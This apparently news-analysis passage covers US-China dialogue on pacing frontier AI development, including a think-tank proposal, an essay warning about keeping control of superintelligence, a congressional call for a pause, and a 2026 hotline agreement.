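Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress wanted officials to raise the idea of pacing frontier AI development. It acknowledged that earlier work had outlined possible methods, but it worried that important groups might ignore the idea until one or both governments called it a priority, or at least a possibility. It thought a shared interest would be enough, even without trust between the two countries. The published results of the autumn talks do not mention pacing, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes it unlikely that American officials pressed the subject.

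In late November the debate in Washington turned to a domestic halt in AI development. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage would discourage countries from racing to superintelligence. In an essay published on 22 November, he wrote that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than people, and called on researchers to leave the "default path". VOA's summary of the essay includes no proposal to China. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted the essay and wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence without waiting until 2027.

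A pause by Congress alone would face the objection Kissinger and Allison raised in 2023, that no great power gives up a technology its rival might use against it. Supporters of a pause would also have to persuade Beijing, and the dialogue is the only official place to do that. Bessent, who leads it for the United States, says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against Chinese models.

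In 2026 the two governments have agreed on a hotline, but neither has announced negotiations on limits. Advocates of limits sometimes hope that a hotline will lead to a treaty, because the 1963 hotline came less than two months before the test ban, but by then negotiators had spent eight years on the ban.
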